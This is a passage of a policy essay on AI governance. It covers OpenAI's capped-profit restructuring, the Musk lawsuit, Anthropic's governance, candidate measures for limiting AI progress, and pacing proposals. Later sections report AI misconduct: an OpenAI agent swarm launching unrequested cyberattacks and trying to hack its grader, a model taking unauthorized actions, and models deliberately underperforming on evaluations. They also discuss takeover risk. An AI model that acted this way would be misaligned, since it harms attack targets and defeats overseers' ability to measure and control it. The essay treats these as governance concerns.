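| $1 trillion | $731 billion | $260 billion |
| $5 trillion | $4.7 trillion | $1.3 trillion |

The break-even point rises if the caps rise. Four yearly increases of 20 percent in Microsoft's target alone would raise it to about $497 billion. The same increases in every investor's target would raise it to about $754 billion.

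Under the cap, the nonprofit gains mostly if OpenAI is extremely successful. Suppose, for illustration, that OpenAI has a 90 percent chance of paying out $200 billion and a 10 percent chance of paying out $5 trillion. The nonprofit would do better with the equity nine times out of ten, but the equity would bring it $177 billion on average, compared with more than $470 billion under the cap.

OpenAI's valuation is another check on the price. If the company was worth $500 billion in October 2025 and the foundation received 26 percent, everyone else received $370 billion. Leaving the warrant aside, the exchange was even if the investors' capped claims were worth about $370 billion. The 2023 targets add up to roughly $100 billion less than that, which suggests that the foundation was underpaid. But OpenAI had raised much more money since 2023, which added to investors' claims, and the targets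 may have begun to rise. Investors had also been buying shares expecting the caps to be removed, so the $500 billion may overstate what a capped OpenAI was worth. The private contracts would show how much the new money added to the claims and whether the targets had begun to rise, but probably not how much the caps lowered the company's value.

### What the calculation leaves out

Under the cap, each new grant of capped shares to employees increases *K*, whereas under the new structure each new grant reduces the foundation's percentage. If the foundation's stake fell to 20 percent, the break-even point would drop from 1.35*K* to 1.25*K*, making the cap look better. Employee stakes can be large. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, revealed at the trial that his was worth about $30 billion.

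Microsoft also benefits from OpenAI in ways other than through its shares. It has access to OpenAI's technology, the value of which *V* does not include, and it will receive revenue from OpenAI's $250 billion of cloud purchases before there are any profits to divide.

The warrant partly makes up for the lost claim on extreme success. If the number of shares stayed the same, the warrant would start to pay once OpenAI was worth more than about $5 trillion, so the 26 percent in the last row of the table may understate what the foundation would get. OpenAI describes the additional equity only as "significant", so outsiders can't tell how much of the gap it would close.

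The nonprofit was also among the last in line to be paid under the cap, whereas its shares already have value. At a discount rate of 7 percent, a dollar received in 20 years is worth about 26 cents today. A foundation that wants to prepare society for AGI has another reason to prefer early money, because money that arrives after AGI is too late for that purpose.

The strongest point in OpenAI's favor is that *V* depends on the structure. If a capped OpenAI had lost investors and paid out only $400 billion in all, the nonprofit would have received $131 billion. An uncapped OpenAI would have to pay out $504 billion for the nonprofit to receive the same amount. Neither side can easily prove its case, because it is uncertain how much the cap was holding OpenAI back.

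The exchange may even have made the nonprofit more careful. Under the cap, it got little until investors had received their full targets and then every dollar beyond them, so its finances improved most if OpenAI took risks with a small chance of very large profits. With ordinary shares, it gains from moderate success and loses when the company's value falls. But the exchange also restored investors' financial interest in extreme outcomes.

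### *Musk v. OpenAI*

Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and donated $38 million to it, sued in August 2024. Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026) describes his two claims against OpenAI, Altman and Brockman. He alleged breach of charitable trust, meaning that they had used charitable assets for other purposes, and unjust enrichment, meaning that they had unfairly profited from doing so. He also accused Microsoft of aiding the breach with its 2023 investment.

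Musk wanted $150 billion in damages, to go to a charitable trust, and an order to unwind OpenAI's for-profit structure (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*). He also wanted Altman removed from the board (AP, 2026, *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*). Musk's damages expert attributed $134 billion of OpenAI's value to Musk's donations.

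OpenAI answered that it had never promised to remain a nonprofit forever and that Musk knew this. According to The Decoder (2026), its lawyers said that his donations came without conditions and that OpenAI had needed to restructure to compete with Google DeepMind. They presented the suit as an attempt to weaken OpenAI, a competitor of Musk's company xAI.

The case depended on whether Musk had sued in time. He had three years to sue for breach of charitable trust, counted from when the breach happened or when he should have known of it. OpenAI pointed out that his direct donations had stopped in 2017 and that it had created the for-profit company in 2019. Musk replied that the breach was not complete, or at least not apparent to him, until Microsoft's 2023 investment removed the profit caps. The caps may have become much looser in 2023, but other evidence indicates that they remained. The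 2023 agreement still set a target for Microsoft's return, and OpenAI didn't replace the capped interests until 2025.

Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers had twice refused to dismiss the case over the deadline for suing, because the two sides disagreed about the facts. On 18 May 2026, after a three-week trial, a nine-person jury took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. The jury was only advisory, but the judge accepted its finding, saying there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for it, and dismissed the claims, including the one against Microsoft.

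Musk called this a "calendar technicality" and promised to appeal, according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*. OpenAI's lead lawyer, William Savitt, called the decision "a substantive one", arguing that the jury had concluded that Musk held his claims back to use against a competitor. The verdict form supports a narrower reading, because the jury answered only the questions about timing.

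The court therefore never decided whether Musk's donations had created a charitable trust, whether OpenAI had breached one, or whether anyone had unjustly profited. It also didn't settle the experts' dispute over whether the nonprofit had received a fair deal from its investors. The verdict leaves open whether a nonprofit may lawfully trade away a cap it had promised to use for the public's benefit.

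### Who may change a cap, and who can enforce it

OpenAI's cap was only as durable as the nonprofit board's wish to keep it. The board approved the exchange unanimously, with advice from independent financial advisers. But the same directors were responsible for keeping the company supplied with money, and investors can make their money conditional. According to Olson, SoftBank kept the option to cut its planned $30 billion investment to $20 billion if OpenAI did not become a for-profit. (Altman later said that SoftBank would pay in full anyway.)

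A drafter could give the power to change the cap to people who aren't responsible for raising the next funding round. The cap could go into the company's charter, and any change could require the consent of a separate trust, a published valuation by an adviser the trust chooses, and notice to an attorney general. The contract could also forbid the company to accept money on condition that it remove the cap. California's 21-day notice is a useful model, although three weeks is very short for a question that took Delaware a year. Making the cap impossible to change would be a mistake, because a company that badly needs capital might then move its staff and technology into a new company without a cap.

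Someone must also be able to enforce the cap. The nonprofit could have sued an investor who took too much, but it had no reason to sue over an exchange it had approved. After that, enforcement fell to the attorneys general, who are public officials with other priorities. The California memorandum applies only to OpenAI and the attorney general, who can end it by written agreement. It gives no enforcement right to donors, employees or the public.

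Musk's case shows how hard it is for an outsider to act as the enforcer. OpenAI changed its structure in steps over several years, and with each step the two sides had another date to dispute as the start of the time limit for suing. A contract could name an outside enforcer, such as an independent charity, and give it the right to see the company's accounts. If the company also had to announce every change to the cap, the enforcer would know when that time limit began.

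### What can replace a cap

OpenAI replaced its cap with foundation equity, which gives a charity a share of the company's success but doesn't limit anyone else's share. Anthropic never had a cap and relies on its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose outside trustees choose most of the company's directors. The trust's special share has no economic value, as Kahn (2026) explained in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, so the trust can influence how the company earns money but receives none of it.

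Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, but the trust still elects four of the company's seven directors, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026). Shareholders elect the other three in a general vote, where one special share gives Anthropic's seven founders 50.1 percent of the votes. Amazon owns 14.6 percent of the company and Google owns 13.4 percent, but their shares carry no vote on general matters. So investors can't replace the board to make the company move faster, though their profits are uncapped.

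Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026) notes that the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy. They have to work through the directors they choose and the advice they give. A committee of Anthropic's board can refuse to approve the trustees' choice for one of the trust's four seats and put the matter to an employee vote, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese summary of a TechCrunch report. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and co-founder, sits on that committee, as Reuters reported in KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*.

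The trustees also appoint their own successors, which keeps shareholders out of the choice but means nobody outside the trust can replace trustees who grow too close to the company. In August 2026 one trustee, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, left to become an Anthropic executive. Critics complain that public shareholders have little say, though another worry is that shareholders might have too much. In October, the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, found nothing in the company's charter that let shareholders override the trust, but suspected that the unpublished trust agreement allowed a large majority of shareholders to dissolve the trust.

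In *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), Anthropic committed 5 percent of its shares, subject to stockholders' approval, to a fund that may donate to nonprofits or pay people directly. The board may add another 2 percent for every 50 percent that Anthropic's value rises above a baseline. At the $1.5 trillion valuation expected before the offering, the first 5 percent would be worth $75 billion. But Anthropic owns the fund outright and its board decides on any increase, so the public has a weaker claim than it would through a separate charity.

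Governments could instead take a share of AI profits for the public. In 2026, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* tied proposals of this kind to the level of unemployment. At about 5 percent, the government would let existing investment accounts hold stakes in AI companies as well as index funds. At 10 percent, it would prioritize expanded unemployment insurance. If unemployment reached unprecedented levels, the country would need new taxes and ways to share the revenue, possibly including a basic income or a sovereign wealth fund, a state-owned fund that invests for the public. Anthropic said it was less certain about this last case.

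| Arrangement | Who receives the money | How much | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's former cap | The nonprofit | Everything above investors' targets | The nonprofit's board, with the investors affected |
| Foundation equity | The OpenAI Foundation | 26% at closing, plus the warrant | The company's board can dilute it by issuing shares |
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | Nobody; the trust chooses directors | Nothing | The trust must consent to converting its share |
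| Anthropic's fund | Nonprofits or individuals whom the fund selects | 5% of shares, with optional increases | Anthropic's board decides on increases |
| Tax or public fund | The government, to share out | Whatever the law sets | The legislature |

A tax has a clear advantage over a company's own promise because it applies to every developer in the country, so none loses investors by being generous. But unemployment is an imperfect trigger, because AI companies could make enormous profits while most people still had jobs, perhaps at lower pay. Anthropic accepts that governments should also watch wages and labor's share of national income.

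An ordinary tax would also do little to make developers more careful. In the earlier example, thorough testing earned an investor $500 million, while a rushed release earned an average of $900 million. A 30 percent tax would reduce those sums to $350 million and $630 million, and rushing would still pay better. Giving a foundation 26 percent of the shares has the same weakness. To change the investor's choice, a tax would have to take a much larger part of the highest gains, as a cap does.

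## Choosing what to limit

A tax on AI profits doesn't restrict how quickly developers build powerful AI. An agreement to slow down does, so its drafters must specify what quantity it limits. Many people support pacing, which means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capability without stopping it, but Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, complained that "no one knows what that means" or how it would work. LawAI (2025), a legal think tank, advised California to define the AI models its rules cover in a way that is clear, adaptable, hard to circumvent and tied to risk. Those criteria apply equally well to a limit, and every candidate quantity fails at least one.

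| What the limit acts on | What someone measures | Who can measure it | How it comes apart from danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Operations used to train a model | The developer, or an inspector with its records | Better methods get more capability from the same compute |
| Capability | Scores on tests | Anyone with full access to the model | Tests miss some dangers, and a model can underperform on purpose |
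| Yearly growth of either | The change since last year | The same people, if the yardstick stays fixed | Slow growth still reaches a dangerous level eventually |
| Research | The share of compute spent on improving models | An auditor inside the company | A small share of a growing fleet of chips may be enough |
| Use of AI in AI research | The age or capability of the models doing the work | An auditor who can read their activity | An older model may already be dangerous |
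| Public release | When outsiders can use a model | Anyone | The most dangerous model may never leave the company |

### Training compute

Training compute is the easiest of these to count. The standard estimate is

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

Parameters are the model's adjustable internal numbers, and tokens are the words or pieces of words that it trains on. For each token, the model does about two operations per parameter to make a prediction, and about four more to work out how each parameter should change. A model with 100 billion parameters that trains on 2 trillion tokens therefore uses

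6 × (100 × 10⁹) × (2 × 10¹²) = 1.2 × 10²⁴ operations.

Some models use only part of their parameters for each token, and for those the formula counts only that part.

An inspector can check the answer against the hardware. A thousand H100 chips, each running at 40 percent of its peak of about 10¹⁵ operations a second, would need about 35 days for this run. If the chips were busy for 100 days, the developer trained something else as well or gave the wrong figures.

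A developer knows how much compute a training run will use before it starts, so a compute limit can stop the run before a dangerous model exists. LawAI's *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* recommends the milder step of using thresholds to identify models that deserve a closer look. An error in that kind of threshold leads to an unnecessary review, while an error in a ceiling either blocks a harmless model or lets a dangerous one through.

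### The compute pause proposal

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposed a threshold that could stop development altogether. Its "Compute Pause Button" would prevent training runs above a set size anywhere in the world by controlling the hardware. Manufacturers would build limits into chips or make the chips run only under license. A registry would track chips from factory to buyer, and export controls and production quotas would restrict supply. The paper acknowledged that parts of the plan, especially the hardware changes, were not ready to use.

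They compared several measures that could trigger the pause:

| Measure | What it describes | How Al Ramiah and colleagues would use it |
|---|---|---|
| FLOP | Total operations in a training run | Main trigger |
| FLOPS | Operations per second that a cluster of chips can do | Trigger based on capacity |
| Memory operations per second | How fast chips move data in and out of memory | Secondary check |
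| Arithmetic intensity | FLOPS divided by memory operations per second, which shows whether calculation or memory is the bottleneck | Secondary check |
| Interconnect bandwidth | How fast chips exchange data with each other | Secondary check |
| Capability evaluations | What a finished model can do | Adjusting the compute threshold over time |

A limit in FLOP restricts the total number of operations in a training run, while a limit in FLOPS restricts how many operations a cluster can perform per second. Al Ramiah and colleagues cited regulatory proposals with figures such as 10²⁵ FLOP for a run and 10²⁰ FLOPS for a cluster. At full speed, a cluster of that size would reach 10²⁵ operations in about 28 hours. A cluster one hundredth the size would take 116 days, so a limit on cluster size can't replace a limit on runs. A worldwide ceiling of 10²⁵ FLOP would forbid runs of a size that companies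 have already completed, since it is a fiftieth of the estimated compute used for Grok 4.

Al Ramiah and colleagues rejected capability tests as the main trigger because testers can look only for dangers they have thought of. But they wanted broad tests to guide revisions to the compute threshold, though they did not specify which tests. If a new model matched an older one's performance with less compute, an expert panel would lower the threshold. They also wanted a substantial safety margin because the tests are imprecise. The European Union's AI Act already lets the European Commission update its compute thresholds without full approval by Parliament.

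### Why a fixed compute limit loosens

The threshold needs revising because developers keep finding ways to do more with the same compute. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of *g* each year, then after *t* years a fixed threshold allows capabilities that once needed *gᵗ* times as much compute. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* quotes an older Epoch AI estimate that the requirement halves about every eight months. At that rate, it halves three times in two years, so the same threshold allows capabilities that once needed 2³ = 8 times as much compute.

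More recent estimates are higher. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, from February 2026, gives a best guess of a tenfold fall every year, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives a still higher estimate, based on tracking the least compute any model had used to reach a given score.

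| Estimate | Yearly fall in the compute needed | What a fixed limit allows after two years |
|---|---|---|
| Halving every eight months | 2.8-fold | 8 times as much |
| Epoch AI, low end | 2-fold | 4 times |
| Epoch AI, best guess | 10-fold | 100 times |
| Epoch AI, high end | 50-fold | 2,500 times |
| MIRI | 60-fold | 3,600 times |

The best guess is that regulators would have to cut a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP to 10²⁵ after one year and 10²⁴ after two to keep restricting the same level of capability. A fixed limit loosens because developers learn to train better models with the same compute. For example, OpenAI's small model gpt-oss-20b, released in 2025, used about as much training compute as GPT-3 did five years earlier but scores far better on MMLU, a broad exam of academic and professional knowledge.

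The range is so wide because developers seldom disclose their training compute and models soon outgrow the tests. Researchers also dispute where the gains come from, which matters when setting a limit. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) traces most of them to changes that help more as models grow. In its experiments, switching from an older network design to the transformer, which modern language models use, made training about six times more efficient at 10¹⁵ operations but 26 times more efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. If that pattern holds for the largest models, a ceiling that stops compute from growing would also slow efficiency gains, and the limit would loosen more slowly than past rates imply. But the experiments stopped at 10¹⁸ operations, far below the frontier. Epoch AI also pointed out that capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training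 compute. It thought the likelier reason was better data, which developers could keep improving under a compute ceiling.

Developers can also train a small model on the outputs of a large one, which is called distillation. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 percent of the larger model's capabilities for about 3 percent of the compute. A limit that covers only the small model's training leaves out nearly all the compute behind it, so a careful drafter would also count the compute that produced its training data.

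### Compute spent after training

The formula describes pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. In post-training, developers then improve the model with practice and feedback, and a limit can count that compute too. Inference, which means running the finished model, is harder to include. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that extra compute during inference also improves a model's answers. A "reasoning" model uses it to work through a problem at length before answering.

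Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, so a model with 100 billion parameters uses about 10¹⁴ operations to write a 500-token answer. If it first writes 50,000 tokens of reasoning, it uses about a hundred times as many operations, but its training compute does not change.

Epoch AI's *AI software progress* compares the gain from reasoning models, on some benchmarks, to the gain from the transformer. It also reports that OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, because it put more effort into post-training a smaller model. A limit on training compute set just above GPT-4.5's level would therefore have allowed GPT-5. If longer reasoning improved models as much as a further tenfold increase in training compute (an invented figure), then after two years developers could stay within a fixed limit and build models that once needed 1,000 times that much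 compute, instead of 100 times.

### Measured capability

A limit on capability would not loosen in this way, because better methods and longer reasoning both raise a model's score. But it would need a score that means the same thing from year to year, and models soon get nearly everything right on any single test. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), by researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, addresses this problem by estimating the ability of each model and the difficulty of each test together, which puts models on one scale even if they took different tests.

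Epoch AI publishes a scale of this kind, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led with 166, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 with 164. On software engineering alone, Fable led with 167 to Astra's 164. Software engineering is closer to what a model needs for AI research, so a limit on the overall score could restrain Astra but not Fable, the more worrying model.

Epoch AI found that the frontier on the index had risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. But the scores are uncertain. OpenAI's o1-mini scored 136.6, with a 90 percent interval from 133 to 138, a range equal to more than four months of progress at the faster rate. It is also unclear whether a point means the same amount everywhere on the scale. A higher score is good evidence of a better model, but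 a rise from 160 to 170 could matter far more, or less, than one from 130 to 140.

A limit based on tests of AI research would give developers, who now want high scores, a reason to want low ones. A company could train its model to do badly on the tests. *How to pace the US frontier*, by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, suggests that evaluators could expose this by training the model further on research tasks, which tends to bring out hidden ability. The evaluators would need access to unreleased models and would ideally keep some of the tests private.

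METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, has tried to measure a single company's pace from inside. It estimated that Anthropic's models were getting better at clearly defined tasks roughly twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Globaia reports that METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Adding other companies' models lowered the estimate to 1.4 times. With this much uncertainty, a regulator could easily mistake a company that had sped up for one that had hardly changed.

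### OpenAI's perplexity measure

In November 2026 OpenAI proposed another yardstick. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argued that developers should compare their models by perplexity, which describes how well a model predicts text it has not seen before. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The evaluator gives the model the first three words and notes the probability, *p*, that it assigned to "chocolate". After doing this for each of the *N* tokens in a text, the evaluator averages the negative logarithms:

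log-perplexity = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*_N) / *N*.

A lower score is better. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one half would score 0.69. KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026) reports that GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 on OpenAI's internal source code. That corresponds to a typical probability of 37 percent for the correct token.

*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes Pachocki's proposal for limits "based on perplexity and other measurements" that developers would not cross until they could monitor AI better. One possible milestone was a method to succeed the current practice of reading a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. Pachocki expected "further transformative capabilities" at a log-perplexity of around 0.68 to 0.70.

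Perplexity has an advantage over compute because it reflects improvements in pretraining methods and data. A developer can also track it during training. But companies divide text into tokens differently, which affects the figures they report. Suppose two models assign the same probability to a passage, and the negative logarithm of that probability is 20. A company that splits the passage into 25 tokens reports 0.8 per token, while one that splits it into 40 reports 0.5. Anthropic uses more tokens per word than OpenAI, so Davidmanheim objected that a simple comparison would put Anthropic's models closer to any limit. Dividing by the number of characters instead solves this, and OpenAI staff replied that such adjustments were easy.

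A bigger weakness is that perplexity covers only pretraining. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that OpenAI's own figures show little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart. Nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from later stages, so a perplexity limit would have missed it.

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov tried to measure how much progress such a limit would fail to prevent. Ivanov used 19 reasoning models whose weights anyone can download, and predicted each model's score on Epoch AI's index from its perplexity and release date. Among models with equal perplexity, scores rose 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 for the best open models overall. A cap on perplexity would therefore have left about 52 percent of the pace of improvement, with a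 range of 35 to 75 percent. Ivanov was unsure that this would hold for the leading closed models. The estimate might also overstate the slowdown, since companies would presumably move their effort to stages of development that the cap doesn't cover.

A developer could also cheat by making perplexity worse on purpose. In Ivanov's example, a model that never produces the letter Z has infinite perplexity but may be extremely capable. Davidmanheim still thought perplexity was harder to game than most measures. A shared limit would at least need a neutral text that no developer had trained on, and OpenAI can hardly share its internal code with its rivals.

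Anthropic has said it prefers capability evaluations but has not named a specific one, according to Don't Worry About the Vase. The legislation Amodei outlined in November would set capability thresholds and block models without matching gains in safety and security. Parekh (2026) reported in *AI* that Amodei also credited OpenAI for its yardstick.

### Research and the use of AI in it

A limit on individual models lets research continue. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, warned of a "software overhang", in which a company keeps finding better methods while it waits for permission to train and can then use them all at once. A rival may also steal the methods in the meantime.

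Limiting the research itself would avoid this. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) proposed capping the share of a company's compute that goes to making models more capable. In their example, a company starts out using 64 percent of its compute this way. They estimated that a 15 percent cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, a runaway period of AI improving AI, by about a year. The company could use the rest of its compute to serve customers or study safety, so it would still earn money from its chips.

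A percentage cap also loosens as a company's total compute grows. If the total doubles every year, 15 percent of it after about two years equals 64 percent of the starting total. A drafter could cap the absolute amount instead, or lower the percentage as the company grows.

Someone also has to decide what counts as capability research. A method for making models follow instructions may make them both safer and more useful. Larsen and Dean would count any work with a positive effect on capabilities, but admitted that the term was hard to define precisely. AI Futures Project suggested making the distinction matter less by requiring companies to devote, for instance, 25 percent of their compute to safety research and publish the results. A company that used this compute to improve its models would pay the full cost but share the benefit with its competitors.

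A limit can also apply to the AI systems used for research. AI Futures Project's main suggestion is that companies do AI research only with models that finished training at least nine months earlier. The training date is easy to record, but an auditor has to judge whether a given task counts as AI research. The rule slows progress only a little if AI contributes little to research, and more as AI contributes more. It also delays the point at which a model could sabotage its successor's training. But people can still improve AI without AI's help, and a nine-month-old model is not guaranteed to be safe. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) slightly preferred compute caps to such a delay. They thought it best to combine the two, because a cap slows research immediately and a delay has more effect later.

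### Public release and assessed risk

Release is the easiest stage to observe, and withholding a model limits misuse by outsiders. But a limit on release does not restrict models that a company uses only internally, where recursive self-improvement would take place. Limiting release alone could make matters worse if the public and the government saw only weaker models while the company's own research accelerated.

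Regulators could instead limit danger directly. Another AI Futures Project proposal would have independent assessors with employee-level access estimate the chance that a company's work leads to an irreversible AI takeover, and the law would set a maximum. The group gave 1 percent a month as an example. If three companies each ran that risk for 18 months, the total risk would be 1 − 0.99⁵⁴, or about 42 percent. The figure is this high because the group thinks the alternative is more dangerous; it put the risk at 75 percent if development continues at full speed. Unlike a compute limit, which treats safe and reckless training alike, this limit would reward a company for choosing a safer method. But nobody can check such an estimate against experience, and a company or government could press the assessors to change it.

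### Defining "a certain rate per year"

OpenAI suggested in 2023 that developers limit the growth of capability to "a certain rate per year". To be workable, the phrase needs a scale, a starting point, a number and a rule for who must comply. Using Epoch AI's index, a draft might forbid any developer to use or release a model that scores above

166 + 7*t*,

where *t* is the number of years since the agreement began. Seven points a year is half the recent trend. (The figures are illustrative.)

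A common ceiling like this is better than a limit on each company's own growth, which would preserve the leader's advantage and give the others a reason to refuse to join. It is also easier to measure, because growth is the difference between two uncertain scores and its error is about 1.4 times the error in one. Even a single score can be uncertain by five points, which is most of a year's allowance, so the agreement has to specify whether a doubtful case counts as a breach.

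The trend depends on which data are counted and which curve is fitted to them. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* compares four ways of choosing the data, such as counting only major releases or every new record, and fits eight curves to each. Ivanov cites another Epoch AI estimate of 16.6 points a year, half of which would be 8.3. An agreement should therefore fix the number of points in advance, along with the version of the index and the amount of reasoning allowed per question. It should cover internal models as well as released ones.

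Nobody can score a model before it exists, so the agreement would also need a compute limit for new training runs. Effective compute is actual compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency. If training compute grows fivefold a year and efficiency tenfold, effective compute grows fiftyfold. These figures are unsettled, and *From AGI to ASI* (2026) conservatively puts the total at only tenfold. If the limit let actual compute double each year, effective compute would still grow twentyfold a year with tenfold efficiency gains. Capability tends to rise with the logarithm of compute, so progress would be only about 23 percent slower than with fiftyfold growth.

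Regulators could correct for this every year:

new compute limit = old limit × allowed growth in effective compute ÷ measured gain in efficiency.

If they allowed threefold growth and efficiency had improved tenfold, the limit would fall to 30 percent of its previous value. They would measure the efficiency gain by how much compute the newest models needed to reach a fixed score, much as Al Ramiah and colleagues suggested.

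Even a well-defined limit on the rate of growth only delays a dangerous capability. At 7 points a year, the index reaches 194 in four years instead of two. An agreement could also set levels at which growth stops until developers meet a stated safety milestone, as Pachocki proposed for perplexity.

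## Setting the pace of development

Drafters of an agreement also have to decide when development stops and when it may restart, whatever quantity the agreement limits. A pause begins on an agreed date and lasts a fixed time. A threshold-triggered halt begins when tests find a dangerous capability and lasts until the developer has adequate safeguards for it. A waiting period follows every new model and delays its use in building the next one. In November 2026 Amodei proposed that American law require a waiting period, and Anthropic adopted a much shorter one as an experiment.

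### A pause for a fixed period

In an open letter of March 2023, the Future of Life Institute asked every AI lab to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's best at the time, for at least six months. It called on the labs to spend those months writing shared safety rules for outside experts to audit, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the labs didn't stop quickly. The letter attracted enormous press coverage but had essentially no effect on the pace of frontier development, according to *What's Happening Now*.

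A pause of fixed length is easy to announce, but it ends on schedule whether or not anyone has solved the problem. Developers can also use the time to prepare a larger training run for when it ends.

AI Futures Project suggested enforcing a pause by making companies use all their computing power to serve customers, which would leave none for training. The group acknowledged that companies might generate and save training data in advance, and that their staff could keep finding more efficient ways to run models. It therefore regarded a pause as a stopgap until the government had rules under which training could resume.

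### A halt triggered by a capability threshold

Safety frameworks are policies in which developers tie safeguards to a model's capabilities rather than to a date. A developer names a dangerous capability, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, decides what test result would reveal it, and tests each new model for it. If a model gets that result and the required safeguards aren't ready, the developer has to withhold the model or, at higher levels of danger, stop developing it.

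The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework set two capability levels. A model with "High" capability needed safeguards before release. A model with "Critical" capability also needed them during development, and OpenAI promised to halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards. For AI self-improvement, one sign of the Critical level was that models advanced by a generation in a fifth of the time this had taken in 2024, or about four weeks, and kept up that pace for several months.

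A company that solves its safety problem quickly loses little time under this arrangement, whereas a fixed pause would delay it regardless. But its success depends on the tests and on who judges the safeguards, and in a voluntary framework the developer runs the tests and judges the safeguards itself. The model also has to be built before anyone can test it.

OpenAI restated its position on 9 September 2026 in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*. Its chief global affairs officer, Lehane (2026), wrote that OpenAI would slow or stop work on any system it couldn't sufficiently safeguard, as its framework required and as it had done before. Lehane wanted governments to establish "shared safety bars for when and how development should slow or stop", and wrote that developers should meet certain bars even if doing so slowed capability growth. OpenAI had also introduced an alignment test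 that its model Astra had to pass before wider use inside the company.

Lehane added that fully autonomous recursive self-improvement was not yet happening and that nobody should pursue it until they could do so safely. The statement does not specify a safety threshold, so it commits OpenAI more to a principle than to a specific halt. It does call on Congress to set mandatory rules based on capability. This is consistent with OpenAI's argument in June that democratic governments, not companies acting alone, must determine the rules (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

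Developers have paused training after incidents. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic paused the training of unreleased models for several weeks in the summer of 2026. The company had reported two incidents in late July, including one in which its model Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions. OpenAI was the first leading lab to reveal a pause of this sort, and Anthropic was the second. Anthropic stopped because of what its models had already done, whereas a threshold is supposed to stop a developer before an incident occurs.

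### Amodei's essay of September 2026

According to Puel (2026), in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l'IA (texte intégral)*, Amodei still thought in January 2026 that it was fundamentally impossible to slow AI down, because autocracies would carry on if democracies held back. On 12 September he published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, asking developers to improve their models more slowly. He gave two reasons for changing his mind.

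AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was doing more of the work of building the next generation. One of Amodei's fears was that this process could outrun people's ability to understand and control the results.

Amodei's other reason was an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others to download. A swarm of OpenAI's agents carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for, on targets unrelated to their task. Agents sacrificed themselves for the success of the group, and the swarm tried to hack the system grading it. The damage was small, but Amodei worried that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm, equally misaligned, could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He pointed out that milder incidents had happened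 at other companies, including his own.

His plan had three steps, which developers and governments need not take strictly in order:

1. Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators continuing, employee-like access, so that they can confirm whether it keeps its commitments.
2. Developers in democratic countries coordinate on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law makes this difficult.
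3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance.

Anthropic committed to the embedded evaluators immediately, without waiting for its rivals. Puel called this the first time a lab had promised to act alone, but thought the measures were modest. Amodei wanted companies to take enough time to align and safeguard each model, and outsiders to confirm that they had, but he did not propose halting training.

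### The five principles of November 2026

Eleven weeks later, on 30 November, Amodei outlined a law for companies at or near the frontier. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, quotes much of it, and Parekh summarizes the rest. It has five principles:

1. A company assesses the risks each time it starts to train a frontier model or to use one internally, and it discloses serious incidents.
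2. Government agencies or licensed outsiders test the models. The government can block a release, a training run or internal use if the risk to the public is unacceptable, but it has to follow a defined procedure so that its decisions aren't arbitrary or secret.
3. Every frontier company admits embedded evaluators.
4. A speed limit prevents full recursive self-improvement. After a company develops a significantly more capable model, it waits perhaps 60 to 90 days before using that model to improve future ones. An agency could lengthen the wait substantially.
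5. Regulators set capability thresholds and block models that pass them without matching gains in safety and security.

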